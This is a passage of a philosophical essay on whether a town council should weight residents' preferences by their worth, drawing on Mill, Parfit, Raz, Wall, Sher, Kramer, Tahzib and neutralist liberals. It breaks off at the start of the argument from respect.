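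A believable place for the break is hard to find. Parfit saw that it could not come near the bottom, since nobody should deny great benefits to the worst-off to save a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. He concluded that it would have to come at the start, with the loss of Mozart, although Haydn's music is also very good. He admitted that the priority view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample that viewing a Picasso may be better than viewing a Braque, but is surely not infinitely better. A finite multiplier avoids this result but leaves the Repugnant Conclusion unanswered.

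The sum that leads to 243 depends on an assumption that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call independence. It says that replacing one thing with another at least as good never makes a larger whole worse. They show what can happen without it. Suppose the first item of each of three types is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further item of the same type adds half as much as the one before. Three of the second type are worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, which is more than one of the first. Three of the third are worth 3.5, which is more than one of the second. But nine of the third are worth slightly less than 4, and no number of them reaches 4, so one item of the first type is better than any quantity of the third.

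Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this strong superiority, where any amount of one good is better than any amount of another. Weak superiority requires only that some sufficient amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. They prove that if the ranking is complete and transitive, and weak superiority holds between the first and last goods in such a sequence, then it also holds between some pair of adjacent goods. In the example, two items of the first type are worth 7.5 and no quantity of the second type can be worth more than 6, so the break remains, though it now takes two of the better items to produce it.

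In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree whether to give up superiority altogether or to accept that a thing can be weakly superior to something only slightly worse. In their later paper, they suggest that the second option may be tolerable for an objective list with perfectionist elements, but seems much less so for two pleasures that differ slightly in intensity. This is a problem for a strict follower of Mill, who has only pleasures to rank.

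Other repairs are still disputed. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tried to defend a strong form of lexical superiority by arguing that goods of different quality are often only imprecisely comparable. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that the view still has objectionable implications. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel develops a theory with a lexical threshold and applies it to the length of single lives as well as to populations.

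Diminishing value would also be awkward for a council to apply. It is plausible within one life, where the hundredth episode of a show adds little to the first ninety-nine, but much less plausible between people. If the council counted each further viewer's 2 units at half the value of the previous viewer's, all sixty viewers together would count for less than two at full weight, even though the sixtieth enjoys the show as much as the first.

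### Weighting an activity and weighting a person

Ranking pleasures by quality invites the charge of elitism. Course notes from Pomona College on Parfit's answer list as a drawback that it gives up utilitarianism's "non-judgmental, non-elitist" theory of value. Parfit himself distinguished perfectionism, which gives most importance to the best things in life, whoever has them, from elitism, which gives most importance to the condition of the best-off people and which he called morally monstrous.

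We can distinguish the two by imagining that a cleaner and a professor who enjoy music equally swap places. The total stays the same if the council gives music a weight of 10, but changes if it gives the professor a weight of 10. Some perfectionist theories fall between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prioritarian version of perfectionism, in which everyone's excellence has value but greater excellence counts for more. In its complex form, the same gain counts for more when the person has already achieved more. A lesson that would improve either of two violinists equally would then add more to the total if the better one received it. This rule directs resources towards people who are already ahead, even though it doesn't single out anyone by name.

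Even a weight on the activity alone can favour a class of people. If only families with money have learned to enjoy music, giving it a weight of 10 multiplies their influence. Mill suggests a partial reply. He thought most young people lose their capacity for higher pleasures because their work and society give them no chance to exercise it, which implies that the remedy is to provide time and opportunity. A council that applied the weight without providing these would deserve the charge of favouring a class. The panel's members also need an education that others lack, so they will tend to come from the group whose tastes their verdict favours.

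### From one person's choice to a collective sum

The judges decide what they would choose for themselves, but it does not follow that a public body may use their answer to settle whose wants prevail. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that superiority can arise at several stages, including between pleasures within a life and between lives within a population, and that a claim about one stage does not entail a claim about another. The last chapter of *Utilitarianism* does include quality in the collective sum, by counting people's happiness equally after allowing for its kind, but that step needs a separate argument.

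One obstacle is that a judge who gives up ten evenings of television for one concert gets the concert, whereas the viewers in the town give up the show and other people get the school. Every utilitarian sum lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, so this objection is not specific to weighting by quality. But a heavier weight for quality makes the uncompensated losses larger, and the judges never agreed to bear such losses.

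Under Mill's stronger condition, a judge refuses any quantity of the lower pleasure that her own nature can hold. That limit also disappears when the council adds people together, because a million viewers can enjoy far more between them than she can alone. Her refusal therefore doesn't show how their total compares with a few children's music lessons. It cannot justify lexical priority in the collective sum, and it supports a finite weight only if the council has some other way to set the number.

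Finally, the figures may already reflect the judges' knowledge. Suppose a viewer learns to enjoy music and then wants the school more than the show. The council should raise her u for the school, as it would after correcting a mistake about how the producers make the show. If it also multiplies her new preference by 10 because informed people prefer music, it counts the same fact twice. For viewers who have never had the chance to enjoy music, the test is a reason to offer them that chance. A viewer who knows and enjoys both but still prefers the show is one of Mill's competent judges, so the test gives the council no reason to discount her preference.

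## Raz's argument that only valuable autonomy counts

Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal and political philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy gives nobody a reason to protect worthless options. He still thought people should have personal autonomy, by which he meant being, to a real extent, the authors of their own lives. His argument applies to a viewer who knows good music and still prefers the humiliation show. She might tell the council that the choice is hers, and that a life goes better for being her own choice, whatever other people think of it. Raz's argument has six steps.

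1. In modern societies, a person needs autonomy to live well.
2. A person is autonomous only if she has the necessary mental abilities, is independent of other people's control and has an adequate range of options.
3. Autonomy is valuable only if she exercises it in pursuit of the good.
4. Her interest in autonomy therefore gives others a reason to provide an adequate range of acceptable options, but no reason to provide or protect worthless ones.
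5. Governments should promote valuable autonomy, so they may create valuable options and discourage worthless ones.
6. Coercion itself damages autonomy, so governments may use it only to prevent harm.

A council that followed Raz could favour the music school because it is worthwhile, but could not fine anyone for watching the show.

Commentators usually call this view "perfectionist liberalism". Raz described his autonomy principle in 1986 as "a perfectionist principle", but he later regretted the word. Toscano Méndez (2022), in *Autonomía personal y pluralismo de valores en el liberalismo de Joseph Raz*, quotes remarks from 2016 in which Raz said that the label names no substantive doctrine and shows only that a writer disagrees with Rawls about how to justify political principles. Raz's view is still a liberal perfectionism in the sense that it counts autonomy among the chief goods and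 limits coercion for that reason.

### Does a good life require autonomy?

Raz did not think that people in every age needed autonomy to live well. In a 2009 interview, published in *Legal Philosophy Through the Perspectives of Moral and Political Philosophy* (Raz, Deng and Zhu, 2025), he called autonomy a "local value" and said that the power to chart one's own course had become a condition of success in most contemporary societies. In *Autonomy, toleration, and the harm principle* (2010), he relied on autonomy's deep roots in liberal culture and said very little about why people should value it.

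One likely reason is that modern societies expect people to find their own work, partners and homes, so a person who cannot choose will probably do badly at all three. But some communities within these societies, such as the Old Order Amish, leave their members much less choice, and it is far from obvious that an Amish farmer's life goes badly.

Toscano Méndez offers a reason for valuing autonomy that does not depend on modern conditions. If there are many incompatible goods and no complete ranking of them, a person has to use her own will and judgement to choose among them. This explains why choice has some place in most good lives, but not why a life with little choice must fail. It seems safer to say that autonomy is one important part of well-being among several. That claim is enough to support Raz's steps about worthless options, but it weakens his limit on coercion, because other goods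 may sometimes outweigh autonomy.

### An adequate range of options

Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit with enough food and water to survive. Nobody is coercing him, but he has only trivial choices and so cannot shape his life. More choices of the same kind would not help. Raz therefore judged a range of options by the capacities it lets people use. Over a lifetime, it should let a person exercise all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, and also let her decline to develop any of them. People have drives to move about, use their bodies and senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. By this test, a second humiliation show would add almost nothing to the town's range of options, while a first music school might add a good deal.

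Raz also held that options depend on shared social practices. A girl who wants to become an orchestral violinist needs teachers, other players and audiences. Robert George (1991), in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, quotes Raz's example of marriage, in which conventions give certain behaviour its meaning and so help make the relationship what it is. If Raz is right, leaving people alone will not guarantee them the options they need, because someone has to keep the practices going. Even a council that funds neither project influences what the town's children can become.

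In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that Raz's test is too easy to pass. The Amish satisfy it, since they have plenty of physical work, affection and things to think about, yet Wall does not believe their community supports autonomy. He also objects that the test covers only the drives people share. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs that farm, and hundreds of other occupations may not make up for losing it. Wall calls such options "vital". Raz partly anticipated this point, writing that people become less able to change projects the longer and more deeply they have committed themselves.

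The objection also bears on Wackenheim's complaint that France had no work for people with dwarfism. A range of occupations that was adequate for his neighbours may not have been adequate for him.

### Does autonomy need a good aim?

The case for discounting preferences by their worth depends most on Raz's claim that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". Cases of wrongdoing support this claim best. For example, a man who freely plans and pursues a cruel career does not have a better life than one who drifts into cruelty under pressure. Raz thought that choosing the bad autonomously actually made a life worse.

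Merely pointless pursuits are a harder case for Raz. Suppose Rawls's grass-counter chose his pastime after trying several others, while a second man counts grass because his employer orders him to and has never let him do anything else. Neither achieves anything, but the first man's life seems better in at least one respect.

Suppose a is the degree of autonomy with which someone pursues an activity, and v is the activity's value. On Raz's view, autonomy contributes something like a × v to the person's life. If v is 0, it contributes nothing, and if v is negative, more autonomy makes the life worse. On a rival view, autonomy contributes a × (1 + v), so it has some value even when the activity has none. If a is 3, the grass-counter who chose his pastime gets 0 from his autonomy on Raz's view and 3 on the rival view. For a cruel career with the same a and a v of −2, the results are −6 and −3.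 Both views therefore imply that autonomy makes the cruel man's life worse, so cases of wrongdoing cannot show that Raz's view is correct. Raz would not have accepted the numbers, because he thought people could not measure basic values on a common scale, but the same point holds without them. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a chapter published in 2025, likewise concludes that Raz's claim about autonomy and the good is too strong.

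Another of Raz's arguments starts from the reasons people have for their goals. He held that a man who counts pebbles on a beach must believe that doing so is good in some way. If it isn't, his desire rests on a false belief, and fulfilling it does not serve his interests. Discounting his preference would then resemble Harsanyi's correction for error. But such an error is about value, so the council could not correct it just by explaining how the producers make the humiliation show.

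Wall thinks Raz's analysis is largely correct, but allows that the man may simply want to count pebbles, without believing he has a reason to, and may benefit a little from getting what he wants. Many people watch television after work simply because they want to. A defender of the viewers could also appeal to the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses it, but this would not establish that the humiliation show has any worth.

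Raz's account of valuable ends can also seem circular. He thought people live well by succeeding in worthwhile pursuits. If a pursuit is worthwhile only because it helps people live well, neither idea explains the other. Raz can avoid the circle by saying that pursuits have value apart from their contribution to well-being, but then, like objective-list theorists, he needs to explain where that value comes from.

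Social practices cannot fully explain what makes an option valuable, since the humiliation show also has conventions and a loyal audience. The argument is therefore incomplete rather than circular. The council would need another theory, such as Sher's, to identify worthless options before it could apply Raz's view.

### Can bad options be necessary?

Wall also disputes Raz's claim that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options, partly because turning something down can give a person more control over her life. A woman who could watch the show every evening, but learns the violin instead, has decided what she will not do as well as what she will. Wall does not put much weight on this, because people always have opportunities to choose badly. If they already have many good options, adding worthless ones will not generally improve their range.

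Wall's more forceful example is Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is immoral, but the art he hopes to make is valuable. After devoting years to painting, Gauguin may need this option to live on his own terms. Wall concludes that some people need options that are in some respects immoral. But he distinguishes an interest in having an option from a claim to it, so Gauguin's interest in leaving does not entitle him to wrong his family.

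This seems a good objection to Raz's general claim, but it does little to help the viewers of the show. Gauguin wrongs other people in pursuing something valuable, whereas the grass-counter wrongs nobody and achieves almost nothing. Wall himself thinks Raz has a strong case about options that are merely worthless. In the town, Gauguin's nearest counterpart would be a gifted producer who wrongs the contestants in making original television.

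### Mill's harm principle and Raz's

Mill's harm principle holds that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good, the offence he causes and the immorality of what he does are not sufficient reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) describes Mill's difficulty in basing this principle on utility. If a harmless practice makes everyone else miserable, suppressing it might increase happiness, yet the principle forbids doing so. The philosopher John Gray tried to reconcile the principle with utility by arguing that societies produce more happiness when they do not always pursue it directly. He later concluded that the attempt failed, partly because even a trivial harm to others would remove the principle's protection.

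Raz defended a harm principle based on autonomy instead. One person harms another by taking away their opportunities or their ability to use them, by frustrating the projects and relationships they have taken up, or by withholding what they are owed. The principle is therefore a guide to promoting autonomy as well as a limit on the state. Under it, the council may tax unwilling residents if others would lack an adequate range of options without the money. Unlike Mill, Raz also allowed some coercion for the sake of a person's own future autonomy.

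Raz thought governments could try to eliminate repugnant options, but not by criminalising those that harm no one. George reports that Raz later clarified that he objected to punishing "victimless" immorality in general. This fits with the kind of perfectionism Raz recommends, which, according to the abstract of his chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), gives up coercion and concentrates on maintaining the conditions for pluralism and autonomy. So the council could subsidise the school or refuse to pay for the show, although Jeremy Waldron objects that incentives can manipulate people too.

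### Does the limit on coercion hold?

Raz's claim that only valuable autonomy counts makes it harder for him to oppose bans. If autonomy has no value in a worthless pursuit, a law that stops only worthless pursuits seems to take away nothing worth having. George, a natural law theorist, agrees with conservative perfectionists and anti-perfectionist liberals that Raz cannot object in principle to coercive laws that uphold public morality.

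Raz replies that coercion does more than stop the worthless pursuit. Prison separates people from their families and work as well as from their vices, so he calls criminal penalties a "global and indiscriminate" invasion of autonomy. Lighter penalties do much less damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who played in England's top division with an electronic tag while serving a sentence for drink-driving. He hardly lacked valuable options. Similarly, a small annual fine for smoking could cost a smoker less than a heavy tobacco tax.

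Raz also argued that coercion expresses domination and disrespect, even when it has little effect on a person's options. He thought social convention had given coercion this meaning because it usually reduces people's options. He allowed exceptions, such as stopping someone from stepping in front of a car.

But an argument from social meaning can also support coercion. The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen argues that slavery expresses indignity even when a contented slave does exactly what he would have chosen. Dan-Cohen thinks criminal law should protect dignity, so he would allow punishment for some conduct that reduces nobody's welfare or autonomy. A council could appeal to dignity to defend a ban on the humiliation show, much as the Conseil d'État did when it upheld the bans on dwarf-tossing.

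Raz's remaining argument compares gains and losses in autonomy. Preventing harm restricts one person to protect the autonomy of others, whereas punishing a harmless pursuit restricts someone without protecting anyone's autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that whether there is a gain depends on the facts. Serious gamblers may lose the families, jobs and hobbies they care about most, so removing the option might increase their autonomy overall. Raz could answer that gambling is then harmful and that his principle already permits coercion. But then fewer pursuits count as harmless. Even the humiliation show might be harmful, if some viewers can't stop watching it and neglect things that matter more to them.

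George therefore seems right that Raz gives no absolute reason against punishing worthless conduct. Raz does provide a strong presumption against it, since imprisoning people for a harmless vice would usually destroy far more valuable autonomy than it protected. The presumption against a small fine is weaker and depends largely on whether the fine expresses contempt. Raz sets no principled limit on the moral goals a state may pursue, so he has to rely on these objections to the means it uses.

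### What a council could conclude

If Raz is right, the council need not protect the show for the sake of its viewers' autonomy. But it might still count each viewer's 2 units because viewers enjoy the show, whether or not watching it contributes to their autonomy. Giving their preference zero weight requires the further claim that satisfying a worthless preference adds nothing to a person's life. Raz's account of well-being lends some support to that claim, but his argument about autonomy does not establish it. If freely choosing even a pointless pastime has a little value, the council has a reason to give each viewer's preference some weight.

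Raz's argument better supports giving the school more weight. If the town's children have few other ways to develop their imagination and skill, the school may help give them the adequate range of options that the council owes them. This argument gives much less support to a fourth music school in a town that already has three. It also gives no reason to rank music above carpentry, because Raz thought that anyone who values autonomy must accept that many incompatible kinds of life are worthwhile.

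The council would also have to consider what viewers would have left if it stopped paying for the show. A housebound man with nothing else to do would still lack an adequate range of options once the show was gone. On Raz's view, he has a claim to something worthwhile he can do at home, though not to the show in particular, and the council should provide that before it ends the funding.

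## Perfectionist arguments that do not rest on autonomy

A perfectionist can favour the music school without asking whether the town's children have an adequate range of options. The simplest argument starts directly from perfectionist ethics. If some lives are better than others, and institutions can help people lead the better ones, then other things being equal we should prefer institutions that do so. Wall, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as a presumption that other considerations can defeat. So a resident who agrees that the school would lead to better lives than the humiliation show, but wants the council to ignore this, owes the others a reason.

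The argument concerns how good people's lives are, while the council's sum concerns what people want, so the argument does not lead straight to a worth filter. Taken strictly, it implies that the council should stop adding up preferences and estimate how much each project would improve people's lives. A viewer's 2 units would then count only if enjoying the show, or getting what one wants, is part of a good life. Weighting preferences by worth makes more sense on a mixed view, on which a public body has some reason to satisfy people's wants whatever they are for, and more reason when they are for something worthwhile.

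Some perfectionists think great art and science have value whether or not they make anyone's life better, so a state could support them without trying to improve its citizens. This reason is not paternalistic, but it would give the state little reason to support a school full of beginners.

### What could defeat the presumption

Some neutralists and anti-paternalists hold that a state wrongs its citizens by promoting even a true ideal of the good. If they are right, the presumption fails however well the policy works. Other objections that might defeat it depend on what the policy does to people. Waldron's complaint that incentives are manipulative is partly an objection of this sort. Sher replied that every government, intentionally or not, shapes preferences by non-rational means and changes the incentives people face, so doing this on purpose need not reduce anyone's autonomy further.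 Wall points out that this does not answer the charge that such policies insult citizens, since the insult may lie in the intention.

The endorsement constraint could also defeat the presumption in some cases. It counts most heavily against pushing people into activities they do not value. A council that stops paying for the show pushes nobody into playing the violin, so the constraint does not rule out cutting the funding. But if the constraint is true, the cut makes no viewer's life better until he finds something else he endorses.

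Governments may also be bad at promoting the good. Wall distinguishes local doubts from global ones. A particular government may have false beliefs about the good, and some goods, such as friendship, may suffer when any state promotes them directly. Perfectionists can accept these local doubts. The global doubt is that no state can promote the good, and perfectionists reply that a state so incompetent could not enforce justice either. That reply seems only partly successful, because officials' mistakes about the good may be harder to detect than their mistakes about justice. People denied a fair trial usually know it and complain, whereas someone who never learned to enjoy music may not know what he missed.

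Wall also considers an extreme case, in which the state would best promote good lives if no official believed it should promote them. A council in that position would have a perfectionist reason not to discount preferences by their worth.

### Does neutrality protect people from the state?

Governments command great wealth and most of the organised force in a society, and neutrality might make them less likely to oppress people by removing one reason to do so. In *Beyond Neutrality*, Sher replied that neutrality is neither sufficient nor necessary for this protection. A government that never oppresses people in the name of virtue can still do so in the name of prosperity or state security. Legal rights can block the most dangerous abuses, and once they do, citizens gain little from also having a neutral state.

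One could object that rights protect people by making the state neutral, as when freedom of expression stops officials from censoring ideals they dislike. Sher replied that legal rights in the United States coexist with public funding of the arts, environmental protection laws and regulation of public obscenity. He also argued that social peace does not require neutrality as a truce between people with rival ideals, because tolerant attitudes have flourished in societies that were not neutral and even passionate believers can usually moderate their demands. The exception is someone who thinks the wicked will spend eternity in hell, but Sher believed that very few people in Western societies had so strong a reason to impose their ideals.

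Simon Clarke, in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager* (2012), thinks the American example is weaker evidence than Sher supposed. A state can be neutral in its constitution, or in its coercive laws, and perfectionist elsewhere. Rawls and Barry both confined neutrality to a core of this sort. If the United States has such a core, neutrality may still be what protects Americans from oppression.

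Clarke then defends state neutrality with a version of Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because a person who wrongly disbelieves loses far more than one who wrongly believes. Clarke reasons that nobody yet knows the whole truth about the good life. Perhaps God requires a certain form of worship, or only reproductive sex has much value, and these goods outweigh letting people choose for themselves. A perfectionist state would then have reason to use force. Clarke thinks avoiding that danger is worth giving up whatever perfectionist policies might have achieved.

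The wager concerns a state that is right about the good. If force really did make people's lives go best, all things considered, a perfectionist might not regard the result as terrible, so Clarke has to assume that oppression is bad for some reason that the true theory of the good life leaves out. The more familiar fear, that officials will act on false ideals, does not depend on this assumption and seems a better reason for caution.

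Both fears apply more to some uses of a worth filter than to others. If the council chooses wrongly between a show and a school, the town loses one year's grant. If the council applied the same weights to every decision, including which by-laws to pass, the filter would extend to the coercive core that Clarke wants to keep neutral.

### Neutrality between ideals that reason cannot rank

Perfectionists can accept some kinds of neutrality. Wall proposes a restricted principle under which the state stays neutral between ideals of the good that are open to people in their society, have adherents there, and cannot be ranked by reason as better or worse than one another. The state may still favour any of these ideals over a worthless one.

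Under Wall's principle, the council could discount the humiliation show but would have to treat opera and football alike if reason ranks neither above the other. It could not, for example, give the opera lovers a weight of 1 and the football supporters 0.9. This protection depends on pluralism being true of opera and football. An official convinced that reason ranks opera above football could accept Wall's principle and still favour opera.

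Equal weights may not be enough for neutrality. If sixty residents would each gain 2 units from a football pitch, and forty would each gain 2 units from an opera season, football wins by 120 to 80. If the same choice comes up every year, opera never gets anything. A council that wanted to support the two neutrally might have to share the money between them over time, and adding up each year's preferences will not achieve that. But Wall requires an ideal to have adherents, so an excellent practice that nobody in the town has yet taken up has no claim to equal treatment.

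In *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* (2024), Wall argues for neutrality in some areas of state action but not others, using religion, language and speech as examples. A council following this approach might judge the worth of television programmes but refuse to judge that of religious services. Wall accepts that substantive and controversial judgements about human goods determine where neutrality applies and what it requires. His approach is therefore unlikely to satisfy people who wanted neutrality in order to keep such judgements out of politics.

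### Excellence as grounds for self-respect

Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, defends public support for excellence without wanting the state to improve anyone. In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), he calls Raz and Sher "edificatory" perfectionists and his own view "aspirational". He starts from Rawls's list of primary goods, which help people pursue a wide range of aims and include the social bases of self-respect. He focuses on *warranted* self-respect, the kind for which a person has good grounds, and argues that a society's impressive achievements are crucial to giving each member those grounds.

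Kramer thinks the state can promote self-respect without breaching neutrality, because people with very different ideals all need it. Reiff (2022), in *Neutrality and Excellence*, agrees, and would therefore call the view a form of liberalism rather than perfectionism. On this reading, a neutral council may fund the arts as long as it does so for the sake of everyone's self-respect.

It is less clear why a violinist's success should give her neighbour grounds for self-respect. He may be proud of her, as people are proud of a local team, but he did not play. The connection is more believable if he taught her, paid towards the concert hall or belonged to the audience that made her career possible. Wall suggests a different good, merited self-respect, which a person has by living a life that really is worthwhile. The grounds for self-respect then lie in the person's own life, but this brings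 back an aim Kramer wanted to avoid, that of improving people.

Kramer's argument would also favour different projects. A great orchestra or football team might be an impressive feat, but forty children learning scales is not. The argument would give the council a reason to give extra weight to outstanding achievement of many kinds, but little reason to discount the viewers' preferences, because their watching the show does not stop anyone else from doing something remarkable.

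Kramer compares edificatory states to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Collis Tahzib, a political philosopher, replies that the comparison begs the question. In *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019), he holds that the state must promote good lives, whereas many perfectionists leave it unclear whether the state must do so or only may. If the state has this duty, its citizens' flourishing is its business and helping them is not meddling, but the reply works only if Tahzib can establish the duty.

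### Flourishing as a requirement of justice

Tahzib tried to do so in *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022) by adapting a thought experiment from Rawls. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their religion and ideals from them. These people want more rather than fewer all-purpose goods, such as income and liberties. They reject perfectionist principles because any of them might turn out to hold an ideal that the state disfavours.

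Laborde (2024), in *A perfectionist original position?*, explains how Tahzib changes Rawls's original position. Tahzib's parties still do not know which ideals they will hold, but they want to flourish more rather than less, and they know that some ways of life allow for more flourishing than others. His examples of lives with little flourishing are drug addiction and counting blades of grass. Since any party might turn out to live such a life, each has a reason to want a state that makes such lives less likely. Tahzib derives this description of the parties from a view of society as a fair striving for human flourishing between free and equal persons, whereas Rawls saw society as a fair system of cooperation.

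Mang (2023), in *Perfectionism, Public Reason and Excellences*, sets out the four principles that result:

1. Everyone has the same claim to a full set of basic liberties.
2. Positions that bring social and economic advantages are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.
3. Social and economic inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.
4. The state establishes and maintains social conditions that promote flourishing ways of life.

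The basic liberties have absolute priority over everything else, and fair opportunity has absolute priority over the last two principles, which the state balances against each other by judgement. The council could therefore pay for the music school with money that would otherwise have raised the incomes of the poorest residents, but it could not restrict anyone's basic liberties to fill the school.

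The parties' fear of a poor life gives them a reason to want help only if the help works. The grass-counter gains nothing from a music school he never enters. If the parties thought such cases were common, they might prefer a higher income for everyone. The weight they gave to promoting flourishing would therefore depend partly on evidence about which policies change how people live.

Tahzib also requires the state to justify its policies to all reasonable citizens, because he values the civic friendship this makes possible. This requirement rules out appeals to Christian, Confucian and Aristotelian ideals, even if they are true. It allows appeals to moral, intellectual and artistic excellence, because he counts anyone who rejects these as unreasonable. A council that followed him could object to the show's cruelty, which bears on moral excellence, but not to its conflict with Christian teaching.

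### Would Tahzib's parties protect a cult?

Laborde doubts that parties who want to flourish would give basic liberties the priority Tahzib claims. She imagines a religious cult that preaches blind obedience to its leader and gets its members to kill themselves to prove their devotion, as Heaven's Gate did in 1997. Parties who dread becoming the grass-counter should dread joining such a cult at least as much. They might therefore let the state restrict the cult's freedom to seek converts, assemble in public or claim religious rights. The state would be limiting a basic liberty because membership is bad for the members, without having to show that the cult violates anyone else's rights.

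Tahzib insists that a perfectionist state would limit only ordinary liberties, such as by taxing people to fund the arts. Laborde replies that Rawls could identify the basic liberties as those that protect his parties' interest in forming, revising and pursuing their own conception of the good. Tahzib gives his parties an interest in flourishing, which may conflict with living by their own ideals. He also says that religion deserves special protection because people reasonably disagree about it. But he denies that judgements about flourishing are in general more controversial than other political judgements, so Laborde thinks he must allow that calling a cult's way of life abject could be reasonable too.

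She is also not reassured by the mildness of his actual proposals, such as educational broadcasting and arts funding, or by his requirement that the excellences have broad and lasting appeal in liberal democracies. The parties in his original position choose neither limit. They agree that the state should promote whatever flourishing later turns out to be, which she compares to signing a blank cheque.

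Tahzib could answer that cautious parties would fear persecution as well as cults, since any of them might belong to a decent religion that officials mistake for a dangerous one. This is a good reason to protect religious liberty strongly, but not to give it absolute priority, because parties comparing risks might accept a narrow law against the most destructive groups. Tahzib could instead give the parties Rawls's interest in living by their own ideals and rank it above flourishing. That interest would secure the liberties, but the wish to flourish would no longer help to secure them. Laborde objects that Tahzib has assumed, rather than shown, that his perfectionism leaves equal liberty intact. She does not conclude that perfectionism is mistaken, or even that restricting dangerous sects is wrong.

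### Would the money ever reach the school?

Mang worries that Tahzib's order of priority protects liberty and opportunity so well that the state would never promote flourishing. In any real society with serious inequalities, more money could always go towards basic liberties and fair opportunity. Tahzib might say that the council may fund the school whenever doing so does not slow progress on those aims. Mang answers that every perfectionist policy could still be cancelled as soon as it conflicted with them.

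He suggests that Tahzib give up absolute priority, but this would make Laborde's problem worse, because the priority of the basic liberties stops the state from restricting a cult for its members' good. Tahzib could perhaps keep that priority and give up only the priority of fair opportunity over flourishing. The council could then weigh a music school against better job training, but not against freedom of worship.

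Mang also proposes a repair that keeps the order of priority. Many moral and intellectual excellences are civic virtues too, since open-minded, fair-minded and intellectually humble citizens make a society more capable of justice. A state that cultivates them is therefore already working towards the principles of justice that come first. He argues that people cannot reliably show these virtues in public without having them in private. This is partly an empirical claim and may be too strong, since someone can be dogmatic at home and still be scrupulously fair on a jury. The repair also does little to support the music school, because Mang thinks artistic excellence can help citizens pursue justice in some ways but argues the case only for intellectual and moral excellence.

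Mang's other objection concerns the word "reasonable". Tahzib argues against a Christian or Confucian state on the ground that people reasonably disagree about those doctrines, and this argument has force because he uses the word in its ordinary sense. But when he sets aside a citizen who sees no value in art, he relies on a definition he has stipulated. Tahzib admits that he does not strictly need the definition but says it makes his reasoning more transparent, while Mang expects it to confuse people. It would certainly not help a council explain to the show's viewers why their preference counts for less, because the council would need to tell them what is bad about the show, not that they are unreasonable by definition if they disagree.

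### Exclusion, discount or subsidy

Like Raz's argument, the direct argument supports excluding the viewers' preference only if the show adds nothing to their lives. Otherwise it supports a discount at most. Sher's case against neutrality removes an obstacle to discounting but gives the council no reason for any particular weight. Wall's restricted principle allows a discount for worthless pursuits but forbids finer rankings among ideals that reason cannot order. Tahzib's theory would let the council discourage worthless pursuits as well as support good ones, once it has secured everyone's basic liberties and fair opportunities. Kramer's argument supports subsidies for excellence and barely applies to worthless pursuits.

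Raising the weight of something excellent and lowering the weight of something worthless can lead to different decisions when there are more than two projects. Suppose the council could also repair the roads, which would bring residents 110 units at a weight of 1. If it raises the school's weight to 1.25 and leaves the show's at 1, the school comes first with 125, followed by the show with 120 and the roads with 110. If it instead lowers the show's weight to 0.8 and leaves the school's at 1, the roads come first with 110, followed by the school with 100 and the show with 96.

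Refusing to subsidise the show would also send the money to the roads, since they beat the school by 110 to 100. But if the producers later ask to hire the town hall at their own expense, a council that has only refused a subsidy can still count each viewer's 2 units in full.

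## The neutralist objection from respect and reasonable disagreement

Even if the humiliation show adds nothing to its viewers' lives, many liberals think the council would wrong them by discounting their preference for that reason. On their view, which philosophers call "political liberalism", reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and a public body owes each of them a justification they can accept. These liberals need not be sceptics about value. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, says that political liberalism must itself have a moral grounding, which he finds in an idea of respect for persons.

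### What neutrality requires

Gerald Gaus (2003) complained in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers know whether they favour neutrality but are confused about what it is. Neutrality could mean that no policy has the effect of helping one way of life more than another. Hardly any policy could meet that standard, since funding either the show or the school helps some people live as they like but not others. According to *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012), on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, laws may have unequal effects as long as the state can publicly justify them.

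A more modest requirement is that the state have neutral aims. It must not try to promote a conception of the good unless society broadly agrees on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two problems with this requirement. A state could satisfy it while promoting a religion that most citizens share, and outsiders often cannot tell what officials are aiming at.

Neutral justification avoids the second problem by applying to the reasons officials give in public. Those reasons must not appeal to conceptions of the good that people reasonably dispute. But a government could then favour one religion on the ground that this keeps the peace. Some neutralists therefore also forbid the state to pursue a neutral end by favouring one conception over others. Neutral treatment would instead let the state promote the good if it supported rival conceptions even-handedly, though most neutralists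 think the state should not promote disputed goods at all.

A worth filter violates neutral justification whenever people can reasonably dispute the council's judgement of worth, because that judgement is the council's only reason for the lower weight. It usually violates neutral aims too, because the council is trying to move money from worthless pursuits to worthwhile ones. If every reasonable resident agreed that the show was worthless, the filter would satisfy both requirements but still violate neutral treatment, because the show would have a weight of 0.8 and the school a weight of 1. A council that lowered the show's weight only to placate protesters would have a neutral justification for unequal treatment, but it would not be using a worth filter.

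Some neutralists also make an exception for consent. A television club whose members had all agreed to let a committee judge programmes could filter their preferences freely. A town cannot easily claim that its residents have given the same consent, because many of them were born there.

### The argument from respect

Larmore, Rawls and Nussbaum differ in detail, but they support an argument of roughly this form:

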